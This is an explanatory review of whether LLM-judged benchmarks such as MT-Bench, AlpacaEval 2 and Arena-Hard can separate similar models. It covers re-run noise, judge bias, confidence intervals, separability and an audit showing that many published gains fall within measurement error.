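# Can LLM-Judged Benchmarks Tell Two Similar Models Apart? Noise, Judge Bias and Confidence Intervals

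## What an LLM-judged score is, and when two scores differ

An LLM-judged benchmark is a test in which one large language model (LLM), the judge, marks the answers of others. Developers use such tests for open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining an economic policy, where no answer key exists and human readers are slow and expensive. Each model's score is the average of the judge's verdicts on its answers to a set of test questions, and researchers rank models by this score.

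The gaps between scores are often small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives two typical cases: a method counts as an improvement because it scores 7.4 rather than 7.2 on the benchmark MT-Bench, or because it wins 34.5% rather than 31.8% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval. Whether either gap shows a better model depends on how the score was produced and how much it would change if the test were repeated with other questions, new answers or a different judge.

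### From a prompt to a score

The model under test answers a prompt, which here means one test question (statistical papers call it an item). A script inserts the prompt and the answer into fixed instructions on what to look for and how to format the reply, then sends the whole text to the judge. The script then extracts the verdict from the judge's reply, converts it to a number and averages the numbers over all prompts.

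Small decisions in this process change the result. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, twice each. With the ordinary instruction, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the instruction also included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Extracting the verdict can also go wrong. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) could not extract about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts from its free-text responses, and afterwards required the judge to enter its verdict in a fixed field.

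Judges work in two main ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge grades one answer at a time on a scale. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, or that they tie. Pointwise scoring needs only one grade per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two particular models, and that grades are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison needs many more judgments as models are added, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (twenty models form 190 pairs).

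Most pairwise benchmarks avoid this by comparing every model with the same baseline model. The score is then a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's answer beats the baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as 100 times the average, over all prompts, of the judge's preference for the model's answer, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. The judge never compares the answers of the two models of interest directly, so a gap between 34.5% and 31.8% is a difference between their win rates against a third model.

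### Three benchmarks that most studies reuse

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Prompts | 80, each with two turns | 805 | 500 |
| Judging | pointwise, 1 to 10 | pairwise, random order | pairwise, both orders |
| Baseline | none | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Score | mean grade | win rate | win rate |

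Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench prompts by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as roleplay, coding and maths. In one prompt, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then, in the second turn, rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge grades both turns, so a score is the mean of 160 grades. Scores in the original paper ranged from 2.61 for LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, to 8.99 for GPT-4. Newer models score near the top of the scale. Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and found a mean of 9.58.

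The AlpacaEval prompts imitate what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, version 2 scores each comparison using the probabilities that the judge assigns to the possible verdicts, so one comparison may count as, say, 0.8 of a win. Published win rates are either raw or "length-controlled". The length-controlled figure estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. The two forms are not interchangeable. For example, Dubois and colleagues list Claude 3 Opus at 29.0% raw and 40.4% length-controlled.

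To build Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They had a language model score the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, discarded the low-scoring ones, and drew two from each of 250 topic clusters. The judge chooses among five levels, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests, converts the verdicts into win rates.

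There is more than one way to convert verdicts into a score, and the choice can change the order of close models. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* leaderboard lists the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 85.2%, Athene-V2 at 85.0% and Llama 3.1 Nemotron at 84.9%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, which puts the graded verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1, lists the same models at 0.714, 0.716 and 0.715, which moves Claude from first of the three to last.

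By late 2026 all three benchmarks are old designs. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* notes that AlpacaEval's official leaderboard has not been updated since 27 December 2024 and contains no frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Current judged tests set longer tasks and often use several judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, as of November 2026, describes GDPval-AA v2.1, in which models produce files for 220 work tasks from 44 occupations. For each comparison the firm draws one judge from a panel of three, and the judge ranks two submissions without knowing which models made them. The results are converted to Elo ratings, as used in chess, with confidence intervals. AA-Briefcase v1.1, with 91 tasks set inside long business projects, combines such comparisons with pass-or-fail checks and counts for 15% of the firm's overall index. Some current tests still use pointwise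 scoring. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 grades replies to 5,000 health conversations against a rubric, and on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 grades replies to 525. Research on measurement error has been slower to adopt new tests. Anand and Ayyagari, writing in 2026, each ran their main experiments on prompts from the three older benchmarks, which Ayyagari chose because published work on model training uses them so often.

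### Where error enters

The choice of prompts is one source of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's prompts as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population and asks how the score would vary from draw to draw. For MT-Bench this population is hypothetical, because the prompts were written specifically for the benchmark, but it is still sensible to ask whether another 80 prompts of the same kind would have given the same winner.

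Scores also vary by chance because language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next. Miller calculates the variance of an average score by adding a part from the choice of prompts to a part from the sampling of answers, then dividing by the number of prompts. In his illustration, each answer is right or wrong, and the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The choice of prompts then contributes 1/12 to the sum and the sampling of answers contributes 1/6, twice as much. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces only the answers' contribution, while adding prompts reduces both.

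A judge given the same two answers again sometimes reaches a different verdict, which is called re-run noise. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it should always choose the most likely next word, does not remove this noise. Ayyagari repeated every comparison ten times at that setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, and rates across judges and benchmarks ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Saved replies can hide the noise. AlpacaEval's script returns a saved verdict for any comparison it has already processed, and Anand found that 99.8% of his first batch of repeat judgments were copies saved by the serving software. If he had not noticed, the judges would have seemed perfectly consistent.

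The last source is the choice of judge. In Ayyagari's tests, MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points depending on the judge, ten times the gap between 7.4 and 7.2. A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change the gap between two models, provided that it scores both. The problem is the model-by-judge interaction, the extent to which that gap depends on the judge. Whether this belongs in the error of a score depends on the claim. The judge can be treated as fixed if the claim is only that GPT-4 Turbo scores model A higher, but a claim that A is better has to allow for how other suitable judges would have scored the models.

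Prompts, answers and re-runs mostly produce random error, which raises scores as often as it lowers them and shrinks as more cases are averaged. Bias shifts scores in the same direction every time, so adding prompts doesn't remove it. For example, a judge may favour the answer in first position, or the longer one. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that a rule that always picks the longer answer matches the majority verdict of human annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for its GPT-4 judge and 65.7% for a single human. A benchmark that used this rule as its judge would have no re-run noise, and enough prompts would make its error bars very narrow, but its scores would still measure only length.

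### Standard errors and the two thresholds

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited sample would give. When each result is simply a win or a loss, Miller gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. A 60% win rate on 500 prompts therefore has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

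A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured score, here from 55.7% to 64.3%. If researchers repeatedly drew new sets of prompts and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, provided that the only error was random.

Published intervals can be narrower than the simple formula suggests. On LMArena's leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus has 60.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points, where the formula gives 4.3. Part of the difference is genuine, because graded verdicts vary less than plain wins and losses. The rest may come from how Li and colleagues obtain their intervals. They resample individual comparisons, and each prompt supplies two comparisons of the same pair of answers. Those two verdicts are not independent, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

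Comparing two scores requires the standard error of their difference. If the scores are independent, this is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the AlpacaEval case, the scores of 34.5% and 31.8% on 805 prompts have standard errors of about 1.7 and 1.6 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if two equally good models would show one at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. This requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors of the difference, or 4.6 points. The observed gap is 2.7 points, and equally good models would show one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

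By this rough estimate, the AlpacaEval gap shows neither that one model is better nor that the two are equal, since the interval for the true gap runs from about −1.9 to +7.3 points. The estimate is somewhat too strict because it ignores AlpacaEval 2's finer-grained verdicts and the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would remove some of the variation caused by prompt difficulty. For the gap to be significant, these refinements would have to reduce the standard error of the difference from 2.3 to below 1.4 points.

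The same calculation isn't possible from the MT-Bench scores alone, because a mean of 7.4 does not show how widely the grades vary. But with 80 prompts, a gap of 0.2 is significant only if the per-prompt difference between the two models has a standard deviation below about 0.9 points. That difference would have to stay nearly the same across tasks as different as roleplay and maths.

Significance is judged on a gap already measured, whereas power is the probability that the test will detect a true gap of a given size. If the true gap equals the smallest significant difference, 1.96 standard errors, random error will push the measured gap below that threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%. To reach the customary 80%, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.80 in all, which is called the minimum detectable effect. In the AlpacaEval example, the smallest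 significant difference is 4.6 points and the minimum detectable effect is 6.6 points.

Published "noise floors" use one threshold or the other, and it is not always clear from the name which one. Miller's minimum detectable effect includes the allowance for power. Anand's "minimum detectable difference" is 1.96 standard errors without that allowance, so it is a smallest significant difference. His floor for a pairwise comparison on 805 prompts with one judge is 9.8 points, while Miller's definition would give 14.0 on the same data. Even 9.8 is about twice the 4.6 points in the example above, which treated the judge as fixed. Anand also counts disagreement among judges over which models are better, so his floor applies to the broader claim that the winner would still win under another judge.

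## The case that judged benchmarks separate models well enough

Researchers built the first judged benchmarks as a cheap substitute for human readers. They argued that a strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and that its mistakes on individual prompts average out over hundreds of them. With Arena-Hard, they also began to count how many pairs of models a benchmark could tell apart. Most of the figures below date from 2023 and 2024 and concern judges that are now outdated, but newer benchmarks still rely on the same reasoning.

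### Agreement with human readers

Zheng and colleagues collected six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench prompts and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers in pairs, which gave about 3,000 votes. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner, they picked the same one 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the figure for GPT-4 and humans was 87%. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

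These percentages leave out ties, and the researchers counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time. Humans agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first turn of the conversations and 67% on the second, and random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 still agreed with humans about as often as another person did, but neither was very dependable on close calls.

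The six models also differed widely in quality, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Agreement was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs but only about 70% for the most closely matched, where random guessing would give 50%. The "over 80%" in the paper's abstract is therefore an average over mostly easy comparisons.

Builders of new benchmarks still use the argument, sometimes on thin evidence. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in Lao, cites 84% agreement on 50 prompts to support its judge. Agreement looks much weaker among strong recent models. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared ten judge set-ups with human votes on 20 popular models. None had a chance-corrected agreement above 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers reached only 0.2 when they relabelled 200 prompts by hand, so judges may still be close to human level on a task where humans often disagree.

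### Errors that average out

A ranking can be right even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose model A gives a better answer than model B on 60% of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. A then wins 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the comparisons. The judge's errors pull the result towards 50%, but A stays ahead, and with enough prompts the benchmark will detect its lead. Because that lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 4, detecting it takes about six times as many prompts as it would with a perfect judge.

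*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found this kind of averaging on Arena-Hard v2.0, the current version. GPT-4.1 judged two models' answers to 500 prompts three times, with the same answers and settings each time. From one run to another, an average of 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. The 21.2% average is higher than the rates of up to 9.7% that Ayyagari measured, partly because Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores.

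A one-point change can still matter on a crowded leaderboard, where the three runs would have ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28. Averaging also doesn't cancel out errors that depend on which model wrote the answer. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 38.3% of the outcomes changed but the score moved by 0.2 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 35.0% of the outcomes changed, and those changes mostly lowered the score, which fell by 4.0 points.

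### Resolution as a design goal

Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to give scores precise enough to tell models apart. Comparing answers reveals little when every model can answer the prompt well, so they kept only prompts that met at least six of their seven quality criteria. To test the idea, they drew 50 prompts at each quality score and compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score.

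They also compared Arena-Hard with two sets of 500 random prompts from the same source, using only one answer order. Arena-Hard separated 80.5% of model pairs, and the random sets separated 74.7% and 76.3%. The choice of prompts had a larger effect on agreement with the human ranking, which was 84.2% for Arena-Hard and 57.5% and 66.1% for the random sets.

With the fixed baseline, 20 models need about 20,000 verdicts, while comparing every pair directly would take 190,000. The scoring also spreads the models' scores out by counting a strong preference as three wins and a slight one as a single win.

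Li and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every model's score. They did this 100 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With so few rounds, each end of the interval depends on two or three extreme values. An earlier post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), gave Claude 3 Opus an interval from 3.3 points below its score to 2.4 above, whereas the paper gives 2.5 on each side of the same score.

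They then used the intervals to compare benchmarks on two measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. Agreement with the human ranking is the average score over the pairs that Chatbot Arena votes can separate. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark separates it in the same order as the votes, −1 if in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark's intervals overlap. The results are for 20 leading models as of April 2024.

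| Benchmark | Judge | Separability | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 91.5% |

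Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, separated 166 of 190 model pairs, while MT-Bench separated 43. Yet MT-Bench's rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.90, nearly as high as Arena-Hard's 0.93. MT-Bench had the order roughly right, but its confidence intervals were too wide to separate most pairs. Rank correlation, which benchmark builders had relied on until then, does not take the width of the intervals into account.

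Separability measures only how precise the scores are, and the rows for different judges show why this is a weakness. Claude 3 Opus separated almost as many pairs as GPT-4 Turbo, but it put more of them in an order that human voters rejected. The 98.6% match with human preferences in the paper's abstract comes from a different comparison, in which Li and colleagues adjusted both the benchmark and the human votes for answer length and formatting.

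### How the choice of models affects separability

Separability depends on the models as well as the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark can separate two models when their scores differ by at least 4 points. If 20 models are spread evenly over 80 points, it separates every pair. If they are spread evenly over 10 points, it separates 41% of pairs.

The 20 models behind the 87.4% had scores ranging from 8.6% for Vicuna-33B to 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, so most pairs were easy to separate. A harder test is to compare only models next to each other on the leaderboard in the post by Li and colleagues. Of the 19 neighbouring pairs, 7 have intervals that do not overlap. Arena-Hard cannot separate any two of the six models that score between 22.8% and 24.8%, which include Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral 8x7B. In the middle of the table, even the 4.2-point gap between Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral Medium is too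 small to separate them.

This test is somewhat strict, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is significant. If the errors are equal and independent, the scores must be 1.41 times as far apart to avoid overlap as to pass a direct test of the difference. But the published intervals are too narrow, because the two verdicts on each prompt are correlated. If the second verdict always repeated the first, the intervals would be too narrow by the same factor of 1.41 and the two faults would cancel. In practice the verdicts sometimes differ, so Arena-Hard's true resolution is probably a little better than the overlaps suggest.

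A few months later, Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) tested a different set of ten highly rated models in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*. They found a separability of 80% for Arena-Hard, 73.3% for AlpacaEval 2 and 84.4% for their own benchmark of 1,573 prompts. They also report that Arena-Hard's rank correlation with the human ranking was only 0.187, but this is hard to reconcile with their agreement score of 75.5%, which implies that Arena-Hard put about 35 of the 45 pairs in the human order. The lower separability is more credible than the low correlation, and the drop is modest because these ten models were still far apart.

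Benchmarks that don't use an LLM judge can also fail to separate the top models. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy and scores answers by fixed rules, separates 155 of 378 model pairs. Among the models tested through their developers' interfaces, it cannot separate any two of the top five, although their scores range from 82.2% to 92.7%. The benchmark has fewer than 140 questions, and even a perfect judge would not remove the uncertainty that comes from so small a sample.

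### Current versions of the case

Arena-Hard v2.0 uses stronger baselines and newer judges, but its confidence intervals are about as wide as they were in 2024. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes the benchmark's prompts as 500 difficult user queries, on subjects such as software engineering and maths, and 250 creative writing requests. The baseline for the first group is o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the official judge is Gemini 2.5. Using the benchmark's own scoring method, Yorke obtained a score of 48.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, with a 90% interval from 46.3% to 50.3%. A 95% interval would extend about 2.4 points to either side.

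Whether a benchmark separates two models depends partly on whether its baseline is near their level. Lushtaku and colleagues used one current judge, Gemma 4 31B, to test two versions of the small open model Olmo 3 7B, one of which reasons before answering. On AlpacaEval the reasoning version scored 54% and the other 44%, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. On Arena-Hard v2.0 they scored 15% and 13%, with overlapping intervals, because both lost to the strong baseline on most prompts.

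Current judged benchmarks work well when models differ clearly. The same judge ranked the Qwen3.5 models in order of size from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with no overlapping intervals, on every benchmark that Lushtaku and colleagues tried except MT-Bench and a multilingual version of Arena-Hard. Strong models of similar quality are harder to separate. For the 20 models with the most votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the rank correlation between current judges and human voters was between 0.67 and 0.78, and the intervals typically ran from about 0.3 or 0.4 to 0.9. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the smaller differences between the models. They also used only 100 prompts per model, which must account for part of the uncertainty.

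Some benchmark builders now publish measures of separation that are harder to inflate by testing a wide range of models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports the share of neighbouring pairs in its ranking whose confidence intervals do not overlap, and the number of models that are statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

The strongest current version of the case is narrower than the 87.4% might suggest. It is that repeating a test with a current judge, pairwise comparison and several hundred well-chosen prompts will give nearly the same broad ranking, and that these tests were never meant to detect small gaps. The results for the Qwen3.5 family and the small changes in Yorke's overall scores support the claim about broad rankings.

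The claim about purpose doesn't fit what Arena-Hard's builders wrote. In their post, Li and colleagues expected developers to use the benchmark to tell apart their own checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Their paper gives checkpoints from the same training run as an example of why separability matters. Researchers who use the benchmark have read it the same way. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a paper on training methods, defines separability as the ability to distinguish models "with small quality differences" and describes Arena-Hard as particularly suitable for that reason.

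However, the builders warned against reading too much into a small gap. They recommend using the confidence intervals to decide whether two models differ, and say that a good benchmark should show uncertainty when models are similar. They also included the Brier score, which penalises a benchmark for being confident about the wrong winner. By their advice, most gaps below about four points in the middle of their own leaderboard are too small to show which model is better, and many comparisons between checkpoints would fall in that range.

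## The case that most small reported gains lie within measurement error

Sceptics of LLM-judged benchmarks argue that researchers often report gains too small for their benchmark to detect. To test this, they collect published gains, estimate the smallest gap the benchmark can detect, and count the gains smaller than that.

The argument is older than LLM judges. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied it to GLUE, a set of language tasks with known right answers. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and estimated the minimum detectable effect for each task, which is the smallest gain its test set could reliably detect. On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was smaller than this minimum. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs, the average claimed gain was 0.63 points and the minimum was 1.62. On the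 larger sets, the average gain was large enough to detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test, and Card and colleagues estimated that only about half of the improvements would have passed one.

Most judged benchmarks are smaller than these test sets, and the judge adds its own errors. Anand's 2026 audit of published gains provides the most direct evidence about judged benchmarks.

### How Anand collected the gains

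Anand used five search queries, fixed in advance, to find 628 arXiv papers from 2024 to 2026. He drew 320 at random and had a language model extract details from each. The extraction succeeded for 312 papers, and 227 of those used an LLM judge to compare systems.

These papers yielded 157 usable gains, each the headline improvement of its paper. Of these, 60 were on pointwise scales that Anand could convert to a common 0-to-5 scale, and 53 were differences in win rate. He left out the other 44, which included composite indices and rubric totals with no stated maximum. Since authors choose which result to headline, these gains are probably larger than the typical gap in the same papers' tables.

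### Gains on pointwise scales

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its version of the small model Qwen3-8B scored 7.8 on MT-Bench, while the best competing methods scored 7.6. The paper gives no interval for either score. Anand converted pointwise gains by multiplying each by 5 and dividing by the range of its original scale. MT-Bench grades run from 1 to 10, a range of 9, so the gain of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × 5/9, or 0.11.

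The median of the 60 pointwise gains was 0.28 on the common scale, and the middle half ran from 0.13 to 0.63. The 17 gains on MT-Bench had a median of 0.17. In Anand's own experiments, the smallest significant difference on MT-Bench was 0.54 for 80 prompts, almost a full point on the original scale. All 17 gains were below this threshold. Nine of the 17 papers stated how many prompts they had used, and their gains were still below the threshold when it was recalculated for those numbers.

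Seventeen is a small number, but this is the audit's only comparison of gains with a threshold measured on the same benchmark's prompts. Most of the other pointwise gains came from tests for which Anand never measured a threshold. When he applied his thresholds for the established benchmarks to all 60 gains, 60% to 73% fell below them, a range he treats as an upper bound.

In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen compared nine training methods and wrote that minor differences on MT-Bench "may be attributed to randomness". When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with each method, GPT-4 Turbo scored every version between 6.7 and 7.0 on MT-Bench, while length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. The SimPO version tied for the highest MT-Bench score with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but with GPT-4 as the judge it scored 8.0, slightly below the model's 8.1 before training.

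Researchers still use MT-Bench despite these doubts. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) attributes the benchmark's weak separation of methods to its small number of prompts and its scoring of single answers, but still reports MT-Bench results. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) describes the same model receiving different scores on the same prompt, but keeps the benchmark so that readers can compare the results with earlier work. Both papers, like *SimPO*, give more weight to AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

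### Gains in win rate

The median of the 53 win-rate gains was 7.0 points. With one judge, Anand puts the smallest significant difference at 10.1 points for 500 prompts, the size of Arena-Hard, and 9.8 points for 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval 2. By this standard, 37 of the 53 gains (70%) were too small to be significant. Averaging two judges lowers the thresholds to 7.5 and 7.1 points, but 27 gains (51%) were still below them.

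These thresholds rest on much less data than the one for MT-Bench. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts, and had complete data for 11 systems and 19 prompts. His estimate of how much the judges disagreed about which systems were better is unstable. If it is based only on the comparisons that showed the tested system's answer first, his figures imply thresholds of about 6 to 7 points, just below the median gain. The 70% could therefore be much too high or much too low.

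### Whether the thresholds are too strict

Anand sets the thresholds by treating the judge as one of many, which makes them too strict for someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 Turbo prefers model A.

His figures also allow a rough estimate of the threshold for a fixed judge. The square of each threshold is the sum of a constant part, which comes from judges favouring different models, and a part inversely proportional to the number of prompts. For MT-Bench, Anand gives thresholds of 0.63 at 30 prompts and 0.54 at 80, which together determine both parts. Removing the judges' part leaves a threshold of about 0.25 at 80 prompts. The same calculation for win rates gives the figures in the last column.

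| Test | Median reported gain | Threshold, judge as one of many | Threshold, judge fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 80 prompts (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.17 | 0.54 | about 0.25 |
| Win rate, 500 prompts | 7.0 points | 10.1 points | about 4 points |
| Win rate, 805 prompts | 7.0 points | 9.8 points | about 3 points |

The objection makes little difference on MT-Bench, where at least half of the gains remain within measurement error even with the judge fixed. It changes the conclusion for win rates, because a typical gain of 7 points is well above the lower threshold. Most of these gains probably show that the chosen judge prefers the new model's answers. They fall within measurement error only if the claim is meant to hold for other judges too.

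Papers on training methods usually make the broader claim that the new method produces a better model, but that claim can fail under a different judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han (2026) had five judges rank nine systems that people had already compared on Chatbot Arena. The judges' rank correlations with the human order ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

Researchers can't always choose their judge, either. Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO training raised a Llama 3 8B model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 3.3% to 23.4%, but OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that judged those answers. When Qu and colleagues tested the same released models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model without SimPO training scored 26.4% and the SimPO version 20.1%, a loss of 6 points instead of a gain of 20. The new judge may not explain the whole difference, because the score of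 the model without SimPO training rose so much that the way the answers were generated may have changed too.

Using a fixed judge does not settle close rankings either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, Ayyagari could not separate 4 to 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in his rankings of ten models, mainly because the benchmarks contain too few prompts.

A further objection is that Anand measured the thresholds under different conditions from those in the papers. For MT-Bench, he used a generic grading rubric instead of the benchmark's own instructions. To check how much this mattered, he graded the same systems both ways, with the same 33 prompts and eight judges. Using the benchmark's instructions lowered the threshold for 30 prompts from 0.61 to 0.56. A reduction of that size would still leave the threshold well above the median gain of 0.17.

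The choice of models is a stronger objection. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt set-ups, whereas papers such as *LSC-DPO* compare several versions of one small model. Versions of the same model are likely to succeed and fail on the same prompts, which would make the differences between their scores less noisy and the true threshold lower. How much lower is unknown, so the 17 out of 17 should not be read as a result about each individual paper.

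The thresholds are lenient in one respect, because they don't allow for statistical power. The minimum detectable effect is about 1.43 times as large as the threshold. On MT-Bench it is 0.77, or 1.4 points on the original scale.

### What the papers disclose

Readers could judge many of these gains for themselves if papers gave enough detail. Anand found that 91.2% of the papers name the judge and 70.0% state the number of prompts, but only 45.8% give any measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, a standard deviation or a significance test. 19.8% report whether the evaluation was run more than once, and 15.9% control the order in which the judge sees the answers.

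The caption of Anand's table of these rates gives the number of papers as 92, while his text gives 227. The text is right, because 45.8% corresponds to 104 of 227 papers and no whole number out of 92 gives that percentage. The 92 is probably left over from an earlier draw of 120 papers, for which Anand reports rates of 45.7% and 20.7%, matching 42 and 19 out of 92.

A human coder who had not seen the language model's answers checked 30 of the papers and agreed with it 88% of the time. The two agreed almost perfectly on whether an evaluation was repeated, but less well on uncertainty, for which Anand's abstract gives a range of 46% to 67%. The figure for answer order probably makes practice look worse than it is. It includes papers that grade one answer at a time, where order doesn't matter. The language model could also credit only what a paper stated, so it would have missed any team that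 compared both orders by running Arena-Hard's standard script but didn't mention it.

Papers that introduce benchmarks report uncertainty even less often. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these papers did not use an LLM judge.

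Anand also asked whether better-documented gains are larger. Of the pointwise gains from papers that state both the judge and the number of prompts, 40% passed his MT-Bench threshold, compared with 24% of the rest. But these groups contain only 35 and 25 gains, so the difference of 16 percentage points has a standard error of about 12 points and is not statistically significant.

### What a gain below the threshold can still mean

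A gain below the threshold may still be real. With the median MT-Bench gain of 0.17 and a threshold of 0.54, the 95% interval for the true gain runs from −0.37 to +0.71. The new method could be slightly worse than the old one or much better than the paper claims. Someone choosing between the two on this evidence alone should still pick the one with the higher score.

*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how judges react to changes in their instructions, shows that a small test can also miss a real effect. An early version with three judges from one company reported no effect on a factuality task. The later version found a combined effect of −0.057, well outside the ±0.02 it treats as negligible. *JudgeSense* warns that a small estimate from a test with little power is not evidence of a small effect.

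Several small gains can also be significant together, even if none is significant alone. If a method beats its rival in four independent tests, each time by half the smallest significant difference, the combined result just reaches significance. But tests that share a judge are not fully independent, because the judge's preferences affect all of them. A paper may also report only the tests that came out well.

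This kind of selection inflates the gains that pass. If the true gain is half the threshold, about one test in six will show a significant improvement, and the gains measured in those tests will average about 2.5 times the true one. Card and colleagues warned of the same exaggeration on GLUE and advised scepticism towards significant gains on small test sets such as MRPC.

A statistically significant result is even weaker evidence if the judge consistently prefers one model's style. Anand compared pairs of answer sets from the same system, so the true difference was zero, and the usual test wrongly found a difference in only 2.5% of cases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, asked whether significant differences in judge scores reflect real differences in human ratings. In his simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false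 positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people. The two findings are compatible because answer sets from the same system have no difference in style for a biased judge to reward.

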